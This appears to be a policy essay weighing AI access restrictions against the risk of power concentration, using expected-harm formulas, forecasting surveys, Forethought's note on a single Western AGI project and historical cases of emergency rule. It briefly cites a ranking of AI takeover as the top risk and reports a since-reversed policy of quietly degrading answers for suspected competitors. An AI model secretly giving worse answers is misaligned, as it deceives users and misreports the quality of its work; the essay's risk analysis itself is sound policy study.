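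Soghoian's claim is still too strong as a description of the past. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method, by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990, but outsiders took only four years to find GCHQ's secret encryption method. Mathematical secrets can last a long time when few people are looking, but AI has greatly increased the number of capable searchers. A government can probably still hope to keep such a secret for months.

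### When narrow limits widen

The pause concerned a small field of research and a few companies. Geo News reports that by early December the NSA was considering much broader rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

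Giving one secretive agency the first look at weaknesses is the most worrying part of the rule, because a measure meant to stop misuse by many people would give that agency a valuable means of abuse. An agency that learns of a weakness before anyone else can warn the public or use it to read other people's messages, and outsiders would not know which it had chosen. The NSA has both protected American systems and kept flaws for its own use, including the Windows flaw that the Shadow Brokers exposed in 2017.

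The NSA's role may already be wider than the public knew. VandeHei reports that it scrutinises unreleased models, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Sam Altman of OpenAI also thinks the government is right to make decisions about code-breaking. They may be correct about each decision. But a company that disagrees with a rule can hardly appeal to the public if the public doesn't know the rule exists.

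Secrecy has let a government widen a narrow power before. A law passed after the attacks of September 2001 allowed the US government to demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that the law covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and the NSA collected them. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it, and Congress ended it in 2015.

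Other limits have become narrower. American rules on genetic engineering were strict in 1976, but officials relaxed them within a few years as experiments turned out to be safer than scientists had feared. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption, and by 2000 it had dropped most of the controls after software companies complained that they were losing sales abroad. Anthropic narrowed its filters on biology and security questions within months of Fable 5's release. In each case the people affected knew about the limits, could complain publicly, and had some influence over those who imposed them.

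A limit is more likely to widen if the people who enforce it gain from widening it. An AI company loses customers if it blocks too many questions, whereas an intelligence agency has no customers to lose when it classifies too much. But an AI company gains an advantage if it can label a rival's research dangerous. A small example is Anthropic's policy, since reversed, of quietly degrading answers for possible competitors, which angered many researchers because it was done secretly.

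How narrow a limit is also depends on what it restricts. A rule against making one virus more contagious can stay narrow because it applies only to that virus. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, which could be broader. OpenAI's o3 beat most experts on the *Virology Capabilities Test* in 2025, so if officials used that test to define the line, the ban would probably cover most of the best general-purpose models that anyone might now publish. Officials could avoid this by requiring evidence of success in a real laboratory before the ban applied, or by allowing release once a developer had removed the dangerous knowledge and testers could not easily restore it.

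A government that wants to keep a limit narrow can publish the rule even if it has to hide the details of a weakness. It can also let a body outside the enforcing agency hear objections, and set a date or an event that ends the limit. In the encryption case, the limit could naturally end once people have moved to post-quantum methods, because the old weaknesses will matter much less then. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move within months, but a waterworks may take ten years, so how long the secrecy lasts depends a great deal on whether officials wait for the last user or only for most.

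## Comparing the expected harms

A few months of secrecy about weak encryption and a permanent American and Chinese monopoly on advanced AI both limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. The first gives one agency a temporary advantage, while the second would give two governments power over everyone else. Judging either restriction depends on how much it would change the risk of misuse by many and the risk of abuse by a few. A general ranking of those two dangers cannot settle both cases.

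### What a restriction changes

A restriction is worth having if

(m₀ − m₁) × M > (a₁ − a₀) × A + U

Here m₀ is the chance of catastrophic misuse over some period without the restriction, and m₁ is the chance with it. a₀ and a₁ are the corresponding chances of catastrophic abuse by those in control. M and A are how bad the misuse and the abuse would be, and U is the loss to law-abiding users, which the examples below omit.

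Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction lowers the chance of misuse from 10 to 6 per cent and raises the chance of abuse from 2 to 3 per cent. It reduces the chance of misuse by four times as much as it increases the chance of abuse, so it is worthwhile unless abuse would be more than four times as bad. If misuse would kill a million people, the restriction prevents 40,000 expected deaths. If abuse would be as bad as three million deaths, the restriction adds the equivalent of 30,000 expected deaths and is still worthwhile, but if abuse would be as bad as five million deaths, it adds the equivalent of 50,000 and does more harm than good.

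The break-even point doesn't depend on how likely misuse and abuse are to begin with. Misuse starts out five times as likely as abuse in this example, but the break-even point would still be four if misuse fell from 50 to 46 per cent and abuse rose from 20 to 21 per cent. People who rank the two dangers, as Amodei does, or who count the victims of past governments and terrorists are comparing m₀ × M with a₀ × A, which doesn't show whether a given restriction is a good idea.

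Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Filan (2025) in *46*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that he ranked AI-enabled coups second to a takeover by AI itself and above biological attacks by terrorists and cyber misuse. He warned that he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He said that very few people want everyone dead, that a pathogen that kills everyone is hard to make, and that powerful people have strong reasons to prepare defences in time. By contrast, he argued, many people want power, some of them will control advanced AI anyway, and once they had seized a country they could keep it.

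Part of this argument assumes that access to dangerous systems will be restricted. Davidson thinks it would not be very hard to keep such systems away from the few people who want mass death, and that past a certain point this might mean preventing the release of open models. His low estimate of misuse is therefore closer to m₁ than to m₀. Someone can accept his ranking and still support the restriction, because the ranking depends partly on it.

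Some measures reduce both dangers, so adopting them doesn't require weighing one against the other. Good security for model weights, for example, keeps them from both terrorists and a foreign secret police.

### Comparing one restriction with another

Advocates of a strict policy usually compare it with doing nothing, which makes it look better than it should if a milder policy would achieve most of the benefit. *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that blanket or permanent limits on access could do harm by centralising power and making society less resilient, but it favours the milder policy of giving defenders a model first. The table gives invented figures for two such policies.

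| Policy | Chance of misuse | Chance of abuse | Worthwhile, compared with no restriction, unless abuse is worse than misuse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 2% | – |
| Defenders get access first | 7% | 2.2% | 15 |
| Permanent ban on publishing capable models | 6% | 3% | 4 |

The ban compares fairly well with no restriction at all. But if a government already lets defenders go first, adding the ban would remove only one more point of misuse and would add 0.8 points of abuse. The ban is then worthwhile only if abuse would be less than 1.25 times as bad as misuse.

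Even without restrictions, people might reduce misuse in other ways. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry spent heavily on restricting access after Anthropic announced Mythos, and too little on policies that would help society withstand cyberattacks. If spending the same money on those policies would have reduced misuse from 10 to 8 per cent, a restriction that reduces it to 6 per cent achieves an extra reduction of two percentage points, not four. It's far from certain that the money would have been spent on those policies, though, and Project Glasswing used restricted access to look for flaws in important software.

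### Which inputs decide the result

The next table changes the original example one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Misuse | Abuse | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% to 6% | 2% to 3% | 4 |
| Most attackers switch to another model | 10% to 9% | 2% to 3% | 1 |
| Hardly any attackers can switch | 10% to 2% | 2% to 3% | 8 |
| Published rules and an independent appeal limit abuse | 10% to 6% | 2% to 2.2% | 20 |
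| The restriction puts one national project in charge | 10% to 6% | 2% to 10% | 0.5 |
| Misuse was unlikely to begin with | 1% to 0.6% | 2% to 3% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the restriction still stops 40 per cent of catastrophic misuse, as in the original example, but the benefit is small because the risk was small to begin with. To calculate a restriction's benefit from the share of attacks it stops, we therefore need to know the starting level of misuse. We can ignore that level only if we already know the change in risk in percentage points.

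The break-even factor depends most on the estimated rise in abuse. An error of one percentage point in the estimated fall in misuse changes the factor from 4 to 3 or 5. If the estimated rise in abuse is wrong by one point, either the factor falls to 2 or the restriction adds no abuse and is the better choice however bad abuse would be.

Researchers have made some progress in estimating how much control would reduce misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if the leading models also had closed weights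 and protection against users who try to trick them, and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Over ten years, these figures come to about a 12 per cent chance of such an epidemic without the measures and 4 per cent with them. This reduction is larger than in the original example, but it is an estimate for all the measures combined. Screening DNA orders gives nobody control over AI, and if it accounts for most of the reduction, a government could get most of the benefit without closing any model weights.

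Such forecasts are also rather unreliable. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues later published. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent. After learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

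The forecasters' disagreement matters more than the revision to that median. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. If a restriction removes a fixed share of the risk, estimates of its benefit differ by the same factor.

Forecasts about abuse are scarcer and answer a different question. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a chance of about 25 per cent that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Both figures estimate the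 level of the danger, but neither shows how much a ban on open weights, or any other restriction, would add to it. The result is most sensitive to the size of that increase.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that covered both dangers. A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The table gives the average probability they assigned to catastrophic harm.

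| Risk | With existing practices | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |

The three-point difference is too small to show that experts consider misuse more dangerous than power centralisation. The two intervals overlap over most of their length. If the two groups of raters are treated as independent, the difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so power centralisation could easily have come out ahead. The intervals also describe only the uncertainty in the panel's average, so they would be narrow even if the experts all agreed on a wrong answer.

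The two categories correspond only loosely to misuse by many and abuse by few. The description of the second, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", includes greater inequality, so an expert who expects AI to make a few people extremely rich could give it a high probability without expecting anyone to seize power. The first category, on weapons, covers both lone attackers and autonomous weapons programmes run by states, so it might include a government that used armed drones on its own citizens. Mass surveillance belongs to a third category, along with disinformation.

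The top level of the severity scale is just as broad. More than a million deaths counts as a catastrophe, and so does a financial loss of $100 billion, which is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life. "Authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, is also at this level, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If so, the two risks could have equal probabilities of "catastrophe" while one was a hundred times as bad. An authoritarian takeover without lock-in is one level lower, alongside events that kill up to a million people.

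The Delphi panel's probabilities look high. In the later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave at most about a 25 per cent chance that by 2031 AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi panel's average was nearly as high for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though its threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion. Part of the gap may come from using an average instead of a median, because a few very worried experts can pull an average up. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who agree to take part in surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

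The column for pragmatic measures is the most relevant to policy. Both risks fall in it, but this doesn't show that governments can reduce one danger without accepting more of the other. The experts rated each risk separately, and the survey described the measures only as pragmatic and cost-effective. An expert could have imagined tighter control of models when rating weapons and tougher competition law when rating power. No expert had to say how tighter control of models would affect the concentration of power.

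### A single Western project

Forethought has examined whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI projects into one. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, which Forethought calls a rough research note, concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad. Forethought's best guess is that merging them is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power.

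The merged project would gain further power from having more resources than any company has now, and no Western competitor would have the expertise or the incentive to expose its malpractice. It would not have to sell its best models to keep its customers, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with. A legislature could impose checks on the project, but these would be less reliable than the competition that makes companies sell access to their models, because an official can reverse a rule, especially once the project has become very powerful.

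Forethought expects smaller benefits from merging AI projects into one. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to steal the technology and would have an even stronger motive. It also expects China to respond by speeding up its own work, so the merger would probably not leave much more time for safety.

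Misuse could still cause more expected harm than dictatorship. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of having the weights of a dangerous model stolen, and that one theft is enough for the model to spread. The chance of at least one theft is then about 23 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent for a single project that is equally secure. If the model could help someone make a weapon that ends civilisation, the added risk of theft could outweigh a considerable increase in the risk of dictatorship.

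Forethought lists this possibility among the ways its guess could be wrong. It doubts that the spread of world-ending weapons would dominate, but admits "we haven't modeled it out". Its main answer is that the government could provide or require strong security at every company. If this cut each company's risk to 1 per cent, the five together would have about the same risk as the single project. The verdict therefore depends largely on whether officials could secure several companies as effectively as a single project, a practical question on which Forethought claims no expertise. Davidson works at Forethought, so his ranking and its verdict are not independent.

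Forethought is more confident that the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly, or it could do only the initial training and safety tests and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Several projects could compete recklessly, or they could need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. Suppose either version of the single project lowers the chance of misuse by four percentage points, but the well-designed one raises the chance of abuse by two points and the monopoly raises it by ten. The well-designed project is then worthwhile unless abuse would be more than twice as bad as misuse, while the monopoly is worthwhile only if abuse would be less than 40% as bad as misuse.

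### Life under a monopoly

How bad abuse of power would be depends partly on how people without power would live. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that most of them might live very well, even if a handful of politicians or executives controlled all advanced AI. It assumes that such AI would make goods and labour extremely plentiful, so the rulers could be generous while giving up almost nothing. If the world economy grew a hundredfold and they gave away 1 per cent of it, everyone else would share as much as the whole world produces today.

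A few rulers with a mild preference for other people's welfare might be enough to protect them. One objection is that selfish rulers would push the generous ones aside. The author replies that a generous ruler with the same devastating weapons could threaten to use them if the others tried to remove him or harm the people he protected. The author compares this to North Korea, which deters a far stronger United States with a small nuclear arsenal. He would still prefer a world in which everyone's welfare and political rights were guaranteed from the start.

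The commenter who welcomed cheap offensive weapons, because he thinks rulers respect only people who can hurt them, also rejects this. He writes that people want to dominate others as well as help them, and that for many the desire to dominate is much stronger. He argues that victims of a cruel ruler might be unable to leave, and that being useful would not protect them, since a slave who mines diamonds produces great wealth and remains a slave. People who had comfort without power would soon lose their comfort.

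The optimist shows that rulers could afford to treat people decently, but not that they would be likely to. The Soviet government, for example, exported grain during the famine of 1932–33. His arithmetic about a few generous rulers also applies to cruel ones. If each of ten rulers independently has a 30 per cent chance of being firmly committed to everyone's welfare, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is. If the chance that each enjoys domination is also 30 per cent, it is just as likely that at least one does, and that ruler would have the same weapons as the others.

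The commenter goes too far in treating threats as the only reason people are treated well. Many countries spend large sums on people with severe disabilities, who threaten nobody. But those people live among millions of voters, some of whom care about them, and no single cruel person decides what happens to them. Under a monopoly, the fate of billions would depend on the characters of a few people and their successors.

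The two agree on more than they seem to, since even in the optimist's version a threat protects civilians from selfish rulers. They disagree about whether a benevolent ruler or the people themselves should be able to make that threat. The ruler's protection is less reliable because it ends if he dies or changes his mind, but giving everyone the means to make such a threat could also let anyone start a plague.

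Two people could agree on what life under a monopoly would be like and still put very different values on A. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats the lasting, severe and global disempowerment of most people as an extreme risk in itself. Someone who agrees will count a prosperous population with no say over its future as a disaster, while someone who cares only about welfare may not.

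### Permanence and extinction

Harm that continues for long enough can outweigh almost any single event. Suppose an engineered epidemic would kill 10 million people once, and a dictatorship would do harm equivalent to 200,000 deaths every year. After 50 years the dictatorship would have done as much harm as the epidemic, and after 200 years it would have done four times as much.

A regime with a constant yearly chance h of falling lasts 1/h years on average. At 2 per cent, that is 50 years, and at 0.5 per cent it is 200. So the case for a restriction could depend on whether AI lowers a dictatorship's yearly chance of collapse from 2 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. There are reasons to expect AI to make regimes last longer, but no one has observed this, so nobody can say how much longer.

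A permanent dictatorship can matter even if it's unlikely, because the formula uses the average harm, not the most probable harm. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that abuse would be as bad as misuse, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be 50 times as bad because nobody could ever end it. On average, abuse would be 5.9 times as bad as misuse. That is enough for the restriction in the original example to fail, even though it would succeed in the more likely case.

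The result also depends on the weight given to later generations. If each year counts 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless dictatorship of this kind is equivalent to about 20 million deaths, only twice as bad as the epidemic. If all generations count equally, its harm has no upper limit.

The harm could also be permanent if misuse caused human extinction. Even without counting future generations, a small chance of extinction greatly increases the expected harm. If one catastrophic attack in a thousand killed all 8 billion people, the risk of extinction would add 8 million expected deaths to each attack, almost as many as the epidemic itself would cause.

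But extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. A plague that killed half of humanity would leave about 4 billion people, as many as were alive in 1974. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which could happen even if people remained prosperous.

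People who care mainly about the distant future can simplify the comparison by counting only permanent losses. Let e be the chance that catastrophic misuse ends in extinction, d the chance that catastrophic abuse becomes permanent, and v the share of the future's value that a permanent dictatorship would destroy. The restriction in the original example is then worthwhile if

4 × e > d × v

Suppose d is 5 per cent and v is one half, so the right-hand side is 2.5 per cent. The restriction is worthwhile if e is 1 per cent, which makes the left-hand side 4 per cent, but not if e is 0.1 per cent, which makes it 0.4 per cent. Davidson in effect gave a reason for a low e when he told Filan that full extinction is hard to achieve with a bioweapon. Optimism about life under a monopoly is a reason for a low v. Someone who multiplies the harm of dictatorship by thousands of years but counts only a plague's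 immediate victims has included permanent harm on only one side of the comparison.

### When misuse leads to emergency rule

Misuse of AI by many could also lead to abuse by a few. After an attack that killed a million people, a government might suspend elections, read everyone's messages and take over the AI companies, and most of the public might support it. People who fear abuse by a few therefore have their own reason to prevent such misuse.

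Let k be the chance that catastrophic misuse leads to catastrophic abuse by the government that responds to it. Each percentage point of misuse that a restriction prevents then also prevents k points of abuse. If a₀ and a₁ cover abuse that arises in other ways, the condition without user costs becomes

(m₀ − m₁) × (M + k × A) > (a₁ − a₀) × A

In the original example, a k of 10 per cent raises the break-even factor from 4 to about 6.7. At 25 per cent, the restriction prevents as much abuse as it causes, so it is worthwhile no matter how bad abuse would be.

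No single value of k fits the historical cases. In February 1933 a fire destroyed much of the German parliament building, and most historians think one Dutch communist started it alone. The next day the government suspended freedom of speech and assembly by an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945. But Hitler was already chancellor and looking for such an opportunity. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, Japan went on holding elections, and in 1997 an official commission refused to outlaw the cult under the law against subversive organisations. How a government responds seems to depend a great deal on what it wanted before the attack. These attacks killed few people or none, so they are weak evidence of how a democracy would behave after a million deaths.

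A restriction can make emergency rule easier. A government with a licensing office, a list of every large data centre and a way to turn off chips needs only to use them differently. Suppose the restriction lowers the chance of misuse from 10 to 6 per cent but doubles k from 10 to 20 per cent. The chance of an attack followed by abuse then rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent, even though attacks have become less likely. Tools that cannot single out one company or country, such as the all-or-nothing signatures Buterin considered for AI hardware, would probably raise k by less than a switch controlled by one minister.

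Smaller attacks might lead to better rules. Some participants in the later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected warning events to bring protective mandates before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. A legislature that had debated such a mandate in advance and given it an end date would be less likely to accept whatever powers a frightened government asked for in the week after an attack.
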